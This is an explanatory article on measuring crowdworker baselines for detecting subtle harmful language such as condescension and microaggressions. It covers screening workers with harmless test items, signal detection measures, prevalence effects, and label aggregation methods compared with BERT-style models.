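# Crowdworker Baselines for Detecting Subtle Harmful Language: Screening Workers on Harmless Examples and Comparing Them with Models

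## What a crowdworker baseline is and why subtle harm makes it difficult

A crowdworker baseline is the score that paid workers recruited through an online platform, usually without special training in the subject, reach on the same items researchers give to a language model. It helps researchers interpret the model's score, since 75 percent correct looks poor if ordinary readers reach 95 percent but good if they reach 60. Subtle harmful language is text that demeans, excludes or manipulates without slurs, threats or open insults. A baseline for detecting it is harder to build and interpret than for most tasks because people disagree about which texts are harmful.

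Suppose someone in a newspaper's comment section argues that the city should cut bus fares. One reader replies, "I don't think the numbers work. Fares pay for a third of the service." Another replies, "Bless you for trying. Budgets are complicated, so maybe leave this one to the adults." The first reply disagrees politely and the second is condescending, but neither contains a word that a profanity filter would catch.

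The two replies are invented, but the questions a worker might face about them come from a real study. In *Six Attributes of Unhealthy Conversations*, Price, Gifford-Moore and colleagues (2020) had 588 crowdworkers judge 44,355 comments from the website of the Canadian newspaper The Globe and Mail. Workers read that a condescending comment generally assumes superiority and implies that the other person is ignorant, naive or childlike, and then answered the question "Is this comment condescending and/or patronising?" A separate question covered dismissiveness, with a note that a comment expressing disagreement "is not necessarily dismissive". The team added the note because workers in small trials had often confused disagreement with dismissiveness.

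A current chat model can be given the same question as the workers, in the same words. Price and colleagues instead used BERT, an older kind of model that Google released in 2018. They trained it further on the labelled comments so that it could score new comments for each attribute. They then compared the workers and the model against the same labels using a measure called AUC, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect result scores 1. BERT did better than a single worker on condescension (0.78 to 0.72) but worse on sarcasm (0.64 to 0.72).

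### The steps of a baseline study

The first step is choosing the items, which largely determines how rare harm will be in the test. Price and colleagues drew short comments at random, and only 5.5 percent were condescending and 3.1 percent dismissive. For *TalkDown*, Wang and Potts (2019) instead searched Reddit for replies that quoted an earlier comment and contained a word related to condescension. Of the 4,992 examples their workers labelled, 65.2 percent counted as condescending. They then built one version of the dataset with equal numbers of condescending and other comments, and another with twenty other comments for each condescending one. They guessed the second ratio from informal observation because they knew of no earlier work measuring how common condescension is.

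Each item needs a reference label, the answer that counts as correct. Researchers can write these labels in advance or derive them from the crowd's answers at the end.

Researchers have long recruited crowdworkers through a few platforms. Amazon Mechanical Turk, where "requesters" posted small tasks for approved workers, opened in late 2005 and once had more than 500,000 workers signed up, according to Kauffman's *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* (2026). Kauffman, who worked there full time, describes the pay as typically too low. Wang and Potts recruited on Mechanical Turk, but nobody can repeat their procedure there because the platform closed permanently on September 30, 2026, according to Amazon's *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026). Price and colleagues used Figure Eight, now called Appen. A third platform, Prolific, supplies participants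 for research studies.

Researchers usually limit who can start the task. Price and colleagues admitted workers from only ten countries, as a rough proxy for good English, and found that far fewer workers then failed their test questions. Researchers also give workers test questions with known answers and remove those who miss too many.

Crowdworkers work quickly, spending an average of 12 to 13 seconds on each comment in the Globe and Mail study. At least three people judged every comment, and the team added a fourth and fifth when the first three did not agree well enough.

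Researchers then combine the workers' answers into one label, most simply by majority vote. Price and colleagues weighted each vote by the worker's record on the test items. If four workers say a comment is condescending and a fifth, with a perfect record, says it isn't, the comment still counts as condescending, but with a confidence of 0.78 instead of 0.80. Wang and Potts used expectation–maximization, which alternates between estimating the labels and estimating each worker's reliability. They inspected the resulting labels by hand and found them slightly better than those from a majority vote.

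The last step is to compare the workers with a model. The human score in this comparison can be the score of one typical worker, as in the AUC figures above, or the score of several workers' combined answer. Combining answers cancels out some individual mistakes, so the combined score is often higher, and a model that scores above one worker may still score below the combined answer of five.

### Reading the scores

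The usual measures are all calculated from one table of counts. Suppose the reference labels mark 20 of 200 replies as harmful, and a worker flags 50 of the 200.

| | Harmful by reference label | Harmless by reference label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker flags | 14 | 36 | 50 |
| Worker does not flag | 6 | 144 | 150 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

Prevalence is the share of items that are harmful, here 20 of 200, or 10 percent. Sensitivity is the share of harmful items that the worker flags, here 14 of 20, or 70 percent. Specificity is the share of harmless items that the worker leaves unflagged, here 144 of 180, or 80 percent. Plain accuracy is the share of all items that the worker labels correctly, here 158 of 200, or 79 percent. A worker who flagged nothing would score higher, at 90 percent, because most of the items are harmless. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging sensitivity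 and specificity, which gives the harmful and harmless classes equal weight. It is 75 percent for our worker and 50 percent for one who flags nothing.

A worker's results in the table depend partly on skill and partly on the response threshold, which is how much evidence of harm the worker needs before answering "harmful". A worker with a low threshold catches more condescension but also flags more polite disagreement as harmful.

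AUC (area under the curve) measures how well a model's scores separate harmful items from harmless ones without setting a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. A worker who can only answer yes or no produces two possible scores and therefore many ties, so the worker's AUC equals their balanced accuracy, 0.75 in the example. This gives the model a small advantage in comparisons like that of Price and colleagues, because BERT could rank comments from mild to severe, while the workers' yes or no answers didn't record any such ranking they might have had in mind.

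Inter-annotator agreement needs no reference label, since it compares raters with one another. Raw agreement misleads when harm is rare, because two people who almost always say "harmless" will agree most of the time by luck. Cohen's kappa, the standard measure for two raters, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the columns of the table held a second worker's answers instead of the reference label, observed agreement would be 0.79. Chance agreement would be 0.25 × 0.10 + 0.75 × 0.90 = 0.70, and kappa would be (0.79 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.30. Fleiss' kappa allows for more than two raters, and Krippendorff's alpha also allows for missing answers. Price and colleagues found alphas between 0.31 and 0.39 for their six attributes, well below what researchers expect for factual labels. They also warn that alpha counts all disagreement as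 error, although some of it may be reasonable.

### Whose label counts as correct

All of these measures except agreement treat the reference label as correct. That label can come from at least four sources, and the meaning of "accuracy" depends on the source.

Researchers often set the correct labels for test items themselves. Price and colleagues did this for their test comments, using only cases they considered clear and definitive. A worker who labels such comments accurately agrees with the team about what counts as "condescending" in easy cases, but this is little evidence that they would agree on hard ones.

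Trained experts can label harder material, but they do not always agree either. In *Finding Microaggressions in the Wild* (Breitfeller, Ahn and colleagues, 2019), three annotators who knew the research literature sorted accounts of microaggressions (small, often unintended slights against members of a marginalized group) into four themes. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.46, which the team calls moderate. Accuracy against labels like these means applying a written scheme as a trained person would, and it is hard to expect crowdworkers to be more consistent than the experts are with each other.

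When the label is the crowd's majority answer, accuracy measures how well a worker agrees with the other workers. Price and colleagues obtained the AUC of 0.72 for condescension this way, by comparing one held-out worker's answer with the combined answers of the others. A perceptive worker who notices a slight that the rest miss is marked wrong.

The people whom the language targets can also supply the label. Breitfeller and colleagues collected 2,934 posts from a website where people describe microaggressions they have experienced. Accuracy on these posts would mean recognizing what a target found hurtful. But such a collection contains no harmless items, so researchers can use it to measure sensitivity but not specificity. Price and colleagues asked workers whether a member of a group would find a generalisation about that group unfair. The resulting labels record what workers believe the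 group thinks, which may differ from what the group would say.

### Negative controls, test questions and attention checks

Experimental scientists use negative controls as a standard way to check whether a procedure gives a signal when there is nothing to detect. *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework* (Hunter, Koenig and Bind, 2025) describes a search for compounds that stop bacteria from forming biofilm, a protective layer. Some wells on the test plate receive no compound, as the negative control, and biofilm should grow there. Others receive an antibiotic known to work, as the positive control. If either kind behaves unexpectedly, the results for the new compounds are in doubt. *Diagnostic Accuracy of a Prototype Point-of-Care Test for Ocular Chlamydia trachomatis* gives an even simpler example, from fieldwork on an eye infection. At about every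 hundredth sample in Senegal, the team waved a swab in the air and kept it as a control.

In a crowdworker baseline, the worker acts as the test, and the negative control is an item known to be harmless, such as the polite reply about bus fares. If a worker flags that item, their flags on other items are weaker evidence of harm.

Not every harmless item makes a useful control. *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) explains that in epidemiology, a negative control must lack the causal link under study but share the sources of bias that could make one appear. For language, this means a harmless item should tempt an over-suspicious reader to see harm, in the way the real items do. Blunt but fair criticism or a friendly joke could do this, but a weather report would not. The analogy is limited because someone always has to judge that an item is harmless,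 whereas an empty well in a laboratory test contains no compound regardless of anyone's opinion.

A test question is any item with a pre-set answer that researchers use to admit, monitor or remove workers. It is a negative control only if that answer is "harmless". Appen's *Test Question Best Practices* advises making test questions indistinguishable from ordinary items and, for yes/no tasks, providing equal numbers with each answer. A researcher who followed that advice would include negative controls, even without calling them that. Breitfeller and colleagues did something similar when they mixed 36 plainly inoffensive posts and 21 plainly offensive ones into their first round to filter out untrustworthy workers. Researchers can also use harmless items only to estimate specificity, without removing anyone.

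Attention checks test whether a worker is reading. Prolific's *Why do you need checks in your study?* allows two kinds. One is an explicit instruction, such as to click "Strongly disagree" for this question. The other is an absurd statement that no attentive person could agree with, such as one about swimming across the Atlantic to get to work every day. Neither may require prior knowledge. A worker can pass every such check and still mistake all disagreement for contempt. Prolific also recognizes comprehension checks, which test whether a participant has understood the instructions. It lets researchers reject a submission over failed attention checks but never over failed comprehension checks.

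### Why subtle harm is hard to label

Subtle harm is hard to detect because it often lacks the vocabulary that usually marks open abuse. "For a female, you've got backbone", one of the microaggressions that Breitfeller and colleagues list, is phrased as a compliment. Perspective, a Google tool that scores comments for toxicity from 0 to 1, gave it 0.12. Breitfeller and colleagues thought untrained crowdworkers were unlikely to identify such posts reliably, so they asked them the simpler question of how offensive a reply was. Microaggressions are also rare, which adds to the difficulty. The team found six in 200 randomly chosen posts from Reddit forums where gender often comes up.

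Much of the meaning also depends on context outside the text. Wang and Potts point out that a remark can be friendly between friends and condescending from a customer to a store clerk. They argue that condescension is often impossible to detect in an isolated sentence, though their experiment supports this only in part. On the balanced data, a BERT model given only the disputed passage reached 0.640 on macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives both classes equal weight. Adding the earlier part of the same comment raised the score to 0.654, and from 0.650 to 0.684 on the data where condescension was rare. But the added text could give the model little information about who was speaking to whom, which is the context that matters in the store clerk example. The workers in the Globe and Mail study had even less context, since they saw neither the news article nor the surrounding comments.

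Many expressions used in subtly harmful language also have harmless uses. People use sarcasm to bully, but also to be funny or to make a fair point. Price and colleagues found that workers tended to label any humour as sarcasm, and that comments labelled sarcastic were, if anything, slightly less likely to carry the other unhealthy labels. Recognizing sarcasm also depends on shared assumptions. Their workers judged "Iran and Turkey are the BEST places to be a woman!" sarcastic with 72 percent confidence, though nobody in the pool was from either country.

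The evidence on whether better instructions help is mixed. Price and colleagues found that longer, more precise definitions did not improve their data, and they did best with workers' own intuitions plus brief explanations. Lees, Borkan and colleagues (2021) reported more success with guidance in *Capturing Covertly Toxic Speech via Crowdsourcing*. They were building COVERTTOXICITY, a dataset of about 50,000 news comments that might contain veiled offence: microaggressions, coded words, hostile emojis, offensive jokes and masked threats. In an early version of the task, workers got the test question "Peter is an idiot" wrong 43 percent of the time, although it is an open insult. The team then added two questions that made workers first think about what overt and covert offence look like, and the error rate on that item fell to 5 percent. Workers still often missed stereotypes and veiled threats,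 so the team added a table of types with examples and reported that accuracy improved again. However, the paper gives error rates only for the one overt insult, and they do not show whether the extra guidance also made workers more suspicious of innocent comments.

The finished labels were still hard to use. Workers chose "covertly offensive" for 38.1 percent of their ratings and "not offensive" for 49.7 percent. When Lees and colleagues trained a BERT model on the data and tested it against the majority label for covert offence, its AUC was 0.59, not far above guessing. The same model reached 0.78 on a separate set of social media posts labelled for implied offence, which suggests that the crowd's labels were part of the problem. The workers' task was also harder because the team had deliberately picked comments that some earlier raters had called toxic and most had not.

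## What performance on harmless examples can show in theory

A perfect score on a test that contains only harmless comments doesn't show that a worker can tell them from harmful ones, because a worker who flags nothing would also score 100 percent. A test with only harmful comments has the same problem, since a worker could pass it by flagging everything. Merritt (2026) illustrates this in *A missed opportunity* with two imaginary airport security screeners. Jason flags hardly any bags, and because 98 percent of the luggage is harmless, he is right about 98 percent of the time. Camilla flags almost every bag and is nearly always wrong. Jason therefore looks like a much better screener than Camilla, even though neither one's answers depend on what is in the bag.

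Research on how people recognize subtle prejudice often has the same weakness. In one study that Merritt criticizes, participants rated five short scenes, four of which contained microaggressions, so Camilla would have scored far higher than Jason. In another, each therapist watched a single video that contained either three microaggressions or none. A therapist who reported a microaggression may have noticed it, or may tend to say yes when unsure.

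### Why a screening test needs both kinds of item

Suppose a study admits workers who answer at least 8 of 10 test questions correctly. Ten coin flips have 1,024 equally likely outcomes, and 45 + 10 + 1 = 56 of these give 8, 9 or 10 right answers. Someone who answers by flipping a coin therefore passes about 5.5 percent of the time, whatever the questions are, but a worker who never flags anything always passes a test of ten harmless items.

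Most workers are less extreme. Suppose worker A flags freely, with sensitivity 0.95 and specificity 0.30, and worker B is cautious, with sensitivity 0.60 and specificity 0.95. If each answer is independent of the others, their chances of getting at least 8 of 10 right are as follows.

| Worker | 10 harmful items | 10 harmless items | 5 of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags everything | 100% | 0% | 0% |
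| Flags nothing | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Flips a coin | 5.5% | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| A (0.95, 0.30) | 98.8% | 0.2% | 13.3% |
| B (0.60, 0.95) | 16.7% | 98.8% | 59.8% |

A researcher who used only harmful items would admit A almost every time and reject B five times out of six. With only harmless items, the researcher would nearly always admit B and almost never admit A. Including both kinds doesn't help much if the mix is lopsided. When 8 of the 10 items are harmless, the worker who flags nothing gets exactly 8 right and passes. Using equal numbers of each kind prevents this, and so does setting a separate pass mark for each.

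Ten harmless questions are also too few to measure a worker's specificity precisely. A worker who wrongly flags about a quarter of harmless comments will still get all ten right roughly one time in twenty.

### Separating skill from threshold

Signal detection theory provides separate measures of how well people tell two kinds of item apart and how readily they say yes. Psychologists first applied it to much simpler tasks. Tanner and Swets (1954), in *A decision-making theory of visual detection*, analysed how people detect a light signal against a uniformly lit background. The theory assumes that every item produces some evidence in the observer's mind. The amount varies with the item and the observer's attention, but it is higher on average when a signal is present. The observer says yes when the evidence exceeds their response threshold, called the criterion.

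For a worker judging comments, the signal is condescension and the "noise" is everything else, including ordinary disagreement. "Maybe leave this one to the adults" would give most readers plenty of evidence of condescension, but a blunt, innocent reply will occasionally sound just as patronising.

Researchers cannot observe the evidence itself, only the answers. As Tanner (1961) explains, they use the answers to estimate two probabilities. The hit rate is the probability of a yes when the signal is present, and it is the same thing as sensitivity. The false-alarm rate is the probability of a yes when there is only noise, which is 1 minus specificity. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, describe how to turn these rates into a measure of skill, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), and a measure of the threshold, c:

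d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] / 2

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.95) is 1.645. The distance between the average evidence from harmful items and the average evidence from harmless ones is d′. A worker with a d′ of 0 cannot tell harmful items from harmless ones. The distance between the worker's threshold and the neutral point halfway between the two averages is c, and a negative c means that the worker leans towards yes. Psychologists often call d′ "sensitivity", but here that word always means the share of harmful items flagged.

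Worker A has a d′ of 1.645 − 0.524 = 1.12 and a c of −1.08. Worker B has a d′ of 0.253 + 1.645 = 1.90 and a c of 0.70. So B is better at telling condescension from disagreement, even though A catches far more condescension. If A became cautious enough to flag only 5 percent of harmless comments, as B does, the theory predicts that A would catch 30 percent of the harmful ones, half as many as B.

Balanced accuracy also ranks B above A, at 0.775 to 0.625, but it depends on threshold as well as skill. Both scores are reduced by thresholds far from neutral. With the same d′ and a neutral threshold, B would score 0.83 and A 0.71.

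The calculation assumes that the evidence follows a normal curve for both kinds of item, with the same spread. Stanislaw and Todorov point out that d′ is independent of the threshold only if both assumptions hold, and they consider the equal spread particularly doubtful. Researchers can't test these assumptions with yes-or-no answers, but they can if they ask workers to rate how sure they are instead.

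Short tests also cause a problem because a worker who flags none of ten harmless items has a false-alarm rate of 0, for which z is infinite. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* describes a common fix, which is to add half an answer to every cell of the table of counts. The worker's false-alarm rate then becomes 0.5 out of 11, or about 5 percent, but with so few items the correction largely determines the result.

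People's thresholds do shift in practice, sometimes much more than their skill. Jakob, Shechter and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On Bias in Detecting Bias* with judgments about gender discrimination. Earlier experiments on that topic had rarely included cases without discrimination. Participants recruited on Prolific first learned by trial and error how a company awarded pay raises. An employee deserved a raise if the average of three performance scores was above 3.5. Participants could go on once they had predicted 18 of 20 consecutive decisions correctly. They then saw 256 decisions with the employees' names and portraits, and flagged those they suspected were biased. In the first study, 64 of these decisions broke the rule.

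Participants suspected bias more readily when the company had denied someone a raise than when it had granted one. Across three studies, this difference in harm had a large effect on their threshold for suspecting bias but only a small effect on their ability to tell biased decisions from fair ones. Someone judging comments might likewise flag a fair criticism because it looks painful to receive. The comparison is loose because the pay decisions, unlike comments, had correct answers that followed from a rule. Jakob and colleagues also excluded anyone whose d′ was below 0.1 because they suspected that these participants had not engaged with the task. Because d′ uses both error rates, this criterion would have excluded both Jason and Camilla.

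### How prevalence can reverse a ranking

Plain accuracy depends on the items as well as the worker. Weighting sensitivity and specificity by the share of items each applies to gives

accuracy = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × specificity

On a balanced set, A scores 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.625 and B scores 0.775. When 80 percent of the items are harmful, A scores 0.82 and B scores 0.67, although neither's accuracy on harmful or harmless items has changed. Their scores are equal when 65 percent of the items are harmful. That is almost exactly the share of condescending comments among the labelled examples in TalkDown, so both would score about 0.72 there. On the comments from The Globe and Mail, where 5.5 percent were condescending, A would score 0.34 and B 0.93.

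Prevalence has an even larger effect on precision, the share of a worker's flags that are correct:

precision = prevalence × sensitivity / [prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)]

| Prevalence | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B | Precision of A | Precision of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 82% | 67% | 84% | 98% |
| 50% | 62.5% | 77.5% | 58% | 92% |
| 5.5% | 34% | 93% | 7% | 41% |
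| 1% | 31% | 95% | 1.4% | 11% |

Counts make the bottom row easier to follow. At a prevalence of 1 percent, 100 of 10,000 comments are harmful. B catches 60 of them but also flags 5 percent of the 9,900 harmless comments, which is 495, so only 60 of its 555 flags are correct. A catches 95 harmful comments and wrongly flags 6,930 harmless ones.

B's specificity would have to rise from 95 to about 99.4 percent for half of B's flags to be correct. To be 95 percent confident that a worker is that good, a researcher would need to see the worker judge about 500 harmless comments without a false flag. Specificity measured on a small balanced test therefore can't show how useful a worker's flags would be on an ordinary forum, where harmful comments are rare.

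The formulas also assume that sensitivity and specificity stay the same when prevalence changes. They may not, partly because harmless comments drawn from a forum may be easier to classify than harmless comments a researcher chose because they look harmful. Workers may also adjust their thresholds for labeling a comment harmful once they notice how often harm occurs.

### How screening changes the baseline

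Landy gives a formula for the threshold that an ideal decision-maker would choose. Measured upwards from the average evidence for a harmless item, it is

best threshold = d′/2 + [ln(harmless items / harmful items) + ln(stakes on harmless items / stakes on harmful items)] / d′

The "stakes" for harmful or harmless items are how much better off the worker is for answering an item of that kind correctly rather than incorrectly. The best threshold for flagging an item is high when harm is rare or when flagging a harmless item leaves the worker much worse off.

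If a worker has a d′ of 1.5 on a balanced set and the stakes are equal for harmful and harmless items, the best threshold gives a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.77 each. If the researcher removes people for wrongly flagging harmless test questions but treats missed harm leniently, the stakes might be four times as high on harmless items. The best threshold would then give a specificity of 0.95 and a sensitivity of only 0.43. Real workers would probably change less, since Landy reports that people typically move their thresholds in the right direction but not all the way to the best one.

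Test questions can also teach workers which answer to expect. Le, Edmonds and colleagues (2010), in *Ensuring quality in crowdsourced search relevance evaluation*, ran five versions of a task in which Mechanical Turk workers judged whether products matched a shopper's search. About 83 percent of the real items were "Not Matching" in every version, but the share of test questions with that answer ranged from 8 to 84 percent. As that share rose, the percentage of non-matching products that workers correctly identified rose from 70 to 83. Majority votes were most accurate, at 87.67 percent, in the version where 47 percent of the test questions were "Not Matching".

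The exact position of that peak is uncertain because only 17 to 37 workers passed the training in each version. The mix of the other answers also varied. But the upward trend suggests that screening workers only on harmless comments might teach them that "harmless" is usually the right answer.

Screening can lower measured sensitivity even if no worker changes their behaviour. For example, the workers in a pool might all have a d′ of about 1.5. Half are eager to flag text, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.60, and half are cautious, with a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.90. The pool's overall sensitivity and specificity are both 0.75.

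If the test admits only workers who get at least 9 of 10 harmless items right, about 74 percent of the cautious workers and 5 percent of the eager ones pass, so 94 percent of the admitted group is cautious. The group's specificity is 0.88, but its sensitivity is 0.62. Its balanced accuracy is still 0.75 because the test selects for caution rather than skill.

This could change the outcome of a comparison with a model. On a set where 80 percent of the items are harmful, the unscreened pool would average 75 percent accuracy and the screened group 67 percent. A model with 70 percent accuracy would score below the unscreened pool but above the screened group. If the screening test had used five harmful and five harmless items, eager and cautious workers would have passed at the same rate, and the mix of workers would not have changed.

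The same strict test would help if workers differed mainly in skill or effort. Suppose half the pool answered at random and the other half had a sensitivity and specificity of 0.80. Screening on harmless items would remove nearly all the workers who answered at random, and average sensitivity would rise from 0.65 to 0.79. A researcher can't tell which of these situations applies from answers to harmless items alone, but could find out by giving every worker a separate set of harmful items before removing anyone.

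Researchers also need to leave the screening answers out of the reported score. The coin-flippers who get at least 8 of 10 right average 82 percent on those ten questions, but they will average 50 percent on the next hundred. This regression to the mean affects competent workers too. If everyone's true accuracy is 80 percent and the pass mark is 9 out of 10, those who pass average 93 percent on the test. Counting these ten answers together with forty new ones would raise their reported accuracy from 80 to almost 83 percent. Le and colleagues avoided this by using accuracy on the test questions to decide whom to block and measuring the results on a separate set of items.

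### Majority votes when workers share a bias

Majority voting helps when each worker is more likely to be right than wrong. It makes things worse for any class of items that workers usually get wrong. Suppose three workers like A judge a harmless comment, each with a 0.30 chance of leaving it unflagged, and their errors are independent. The chance that at least two of them leave it unflagged is

3 × 0.30² × 0.70 + 0.30³ = 0.216

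The majority's specificity is therefore about 0.22, lower than any single worker's, and with five workers it falls to 0.16. Voting raises sensitivity from 0.95 to 0.99, so a researcher who tested only harmful items would think it had improved the baseline. On a balanced set, however, it lowers accuracy from 62.5 to 60 percent. Worker A is invented, but some real crowds also flag far too much harmless text.

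This result depends on the workers making errors independently. If certain harmless comments fool everyone and the rest fool nobody, all three workers agree, and the vote gives the same answer as any one of them. Real crowds probably fall between independent and identical errors, since some harmless comments are much easier to misread than others.

Agreement between workers won't reveal the problem. Two workers like A agree on 58 percent of harmless comments, mostly because both flag them, although each is right on only 30 percent. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, by Passonneau and Carpenter, gives several reasons why high agreement does not guarantee good labels. One is that raters may share a bias, as these two do, which makes their agreement overstate their accuracy. Another is that difficult items can lead all the raters to make the same mistake.

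### Estimating error rates without known answers

Researchers can sometimes correct for such leanings without knowing the right answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a method for medical records, where observers make errors and the patient's "true" response may be unavailable. For a yes-or-no task, their model has one parameter for prevalence and two for each worker, sensitivity and specificity.

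The calculation usually starts with a rough guess at the labels, such as the share of workers who flagged each comment. It estimates prevalence and each worker's two rates as if these guesses were correct. It then uses those estimates to calculate a new probability that each comment is harmful, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing much. This method, which Dawid and Skene call "slow but sure", is expectation–maximization. Wang and Potts used it for TalkDown.

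Workers' error rates can be estimated without an answer key from the patterns of agreement among them. Three workers can answer a yes-or-no question in eight different combinations. The frequencies of these combinations add up to 1, so only seven of them are independent. The model has seven unknowns, two rates for each worker plus prevalence, so three workers are just enough in principle. Estimates from a small number of comments would still be very uncertain.

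Passonneau and Carpenter give an example in which the model's label differs from the majority vote. Their labels are abstract but can easily be read as judgments of harm. Prevalence is 0.20, and three workers have the following rates.

| Worker | Sensitivity | Specificity | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.60 | Harmful |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.70 | Harmful |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.80 | Harmless |

If the comment is harmful, two workers flagged it correctly and worker 3 missed it. The weight of this possibility is 0.20 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975. If the comment is harmless, two workers flagged it wrongly and worker 3 was right, which has a weight of 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768. Dividing the first weight by the sum of the two gives a probability of 0.11 that the comment is harmful. This is partly due to the low prevalence, but even on a balanced set the probability would be 0.34, so worker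 3 would still be more likely to be right.

In the model, a worker who answers "harmful" 90 percent of the time regardless of the comment has no influence on the result, because that answer is equally likely whether the comment is harmful or harmless. A biased worker can still provide useful information. Worker A leaves 30 percent of harmless comments unflagged but only 5 percent of harmful ones, so an unflagged comment from A is strong evidence that the comment is harmless.

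For three workers like A and a balanced set, the model would label a comment harmful only if all three flagged it. This rule has a sensitivity of 0.86 and a specificity of 0.66, for a balanced accuracy of 0.76, compared with 0.60 for the majority vote.

These gains depend on the model's assumptions that each worker's error rates are the same for every comment of a given kind and that errors are independent once the true label is fixed. Subtle harm is likely to violate both, because some comments are much harder than others and workers tend to get the same ones wrong. If most of a crowd reads a certain kind of polite disagreement as contempt, the model can infer the wrong label and underestimate the accuracy of the workers who read it correctly. Passonneau and Carpenter make a similar point about workers who deliberately give wrong answers: if there are too many of them, the model cannot separate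 "the truth from the lies". Harmless items with answers set in advance could expose such a shared error if they include the kind of disagreement that the crowd misreads.

The model also assumes that every comment has one true label. *Designing Evaluations of Machine Learning Models for Subjective Inference* (Balayn and Bozzon, 2019) objects to this assumption for toxicity judgments, arguing that majority votes and probabilistic methods both discard valid differences of opinion when they reduce several answers to one.

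## How studies have screened their workers

Studies differ widely in how many workers they reject. One team studying personal attacks on Wikipedia removed about 2 percent of its workers, while another, which needed workers to judge text summaries, kept 12 of 200. Researchers can screen workers before the task, using platform records or a test. They can also hide test questions among the real items or discard suspicious answers at the end. Most studies combine several of these steps.

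### Approval rates and other platform records

The simplest filter is a worker's approval rate, the share of earlier submissions that requesters accepted. On Mechanical Turk, researchers often combined it with a minimum number of accepted tasks. *Call me sexist, but* (Samory, Sen and colleagues, 2020) collected judgments on sexist tweets and survey statements from workers with more than 10,000 accepted tasks and an approval rate above 99 percent. *Human-Guided Fair Classification for Natural Language Processing* (Dorner, Peychev and colleagues, 2022) required more than 5,000 accepted tasks and 97 percent approval. Its workers judged whether a moderator should treat two comments alike if they differ mainly in the demographic group they mention. *ModelCitizens* (2025), an online safety dataset labelled by people inside and outside the groups concerned, accepted Prolific workers with approval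 rates as low as 50 percent.

A high approval rate shows only that earlier requesters accepted the work, perhaps on quite different tasks. Rizoiu, Khuu and colleagues (2026), in *Brexit Means Brexit*, found that screening on approval rates was not enough. They asked eight workers to label each of several thousand Reddit posts as for Brexit, against it or neither. In small trial batches, requiring at least 1,000 accepted tasks and 98 percent approval raised agreement by 4.5 percent. With the best settings, 79.8 percent of answers matched the majority label. The figure fell to 74.6 and 71.0 percent in the first two full batches because a few prolific workers were labelling posts at random or by a fixed rule without reading them. Rizoiu and colleagues say such workers can keep a good record because requesters are often reluctant to reject work.

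In *A Needle in a Haystack*, Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2023) recruited people to judge summaries of documents. They admitted only workers in the United States with more than 1,000 accepted tasks and an approval rate of at least 99 percent, but 62 of the 200 who took part still failed an attention check that told them which answers to select.

The people whom a platform filter excludes never start the task, so they don't appear in any study's removal rate.

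### Tests before the task

Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2017), in *Ex Machina*, screened workers with a short entry test. They recruited the workers on CrowdFlower, later called Figure Eight, to label personal attacks in Wikipedia discussions. Workers had to say whether a comment contained a personal attack or harassment and, if so, whether it targeted the recipient, targeted someone else, or only quoted an attack. The team tried several wordings of the question on 1,000 comments and kept the one that produced the highest agreement.

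Each worker first answered 10 test questions, which the platform drew at random from a pool balanced between attacks and harmless comments. The team removed anyone who scored below 70 percent, which excluded about 2 percent of contributors. More test questions then appeared among the real items at a rate of 10 percent. At least ten people judged every comment. The team then deleted answers in which a worker had marked the same comment as both an attack and harmless. Krippendorff's alpha for the final data was 0.45.

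The entry test was lenient. Someone answering by coin flip would get the 7 out of 10 needed to pass about 17 percent of the time. A worker who never flags anything would pass about as often, because the pool was balanced but a worker's ten questions could still be mostly harmless comments. Worker A from the previous section, who wrongly flags 70 percent of harmless comments, would pass about 45 percent of the time.

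Yet the test removed only 2 percent of contributors. Someone answering by coin flip would fail it 83 percent of the time, so at most about 2.4 percent of contributors were answering that way. The test therefore had little effect on who did the work, and a human baseline from this study describes nearly everyone who took up the task. The failure rate was probably also low because of the subject, since the study's example of an attack, "you suck", is much easier to recognize than condescension.

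Samory and colleagues required workers to classify four out of five sentences correctly, to make sure they understood sexism as the codebook defined it and did not apply "overly subjective notions" of their own. The test could also exclude people who understood the definition but disagreed with how the researchers applied it. A worker who flagged every sentence would pass if at least four of the five were sexist. The team released the sentences with its data but did not report in the paper how many were sexist.

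The answers to test questions can be wrong, so Dorner and colleagues checked theirs with unusual care. They wrote 11 pairs of comments with fairly obvious answers and paid ten workers to judge them and explain every decision. A pair went into the test only if at least eight of the ten gave the intended answer and nobody made a convincing argument against it. New workers then had to get nine out of ten right. The team introduced this test after pilot studies attracted many bots, malicious workers and people who misunderstood the task.

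Stricter tests can turn away most candidates. For *BeaverTails*, a dataset of chatbot answers labelled for 14 kinds of harm, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) required workers to match the research team's answers at least 90 percent of the time, and kept 70 of about 200 candidates. These were full-time workers hired through a data-labelling company, so they were more like ordinary employees than crowdworkers on a platform.

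A test with a lower pass mark can be just as hard. *HarmThoughts* (2026), a dataset of harmful reasoning written by AI models, kept the 8 of 12 candidates who scored above 60 percent on a test that concentrated on similar labels, such as "Risk Acknowledgment" and "Performative Safety". A score of 60 percent is much better when there are many labels to choose from than on a yes-or-no question, where guessing gives 50 percent.

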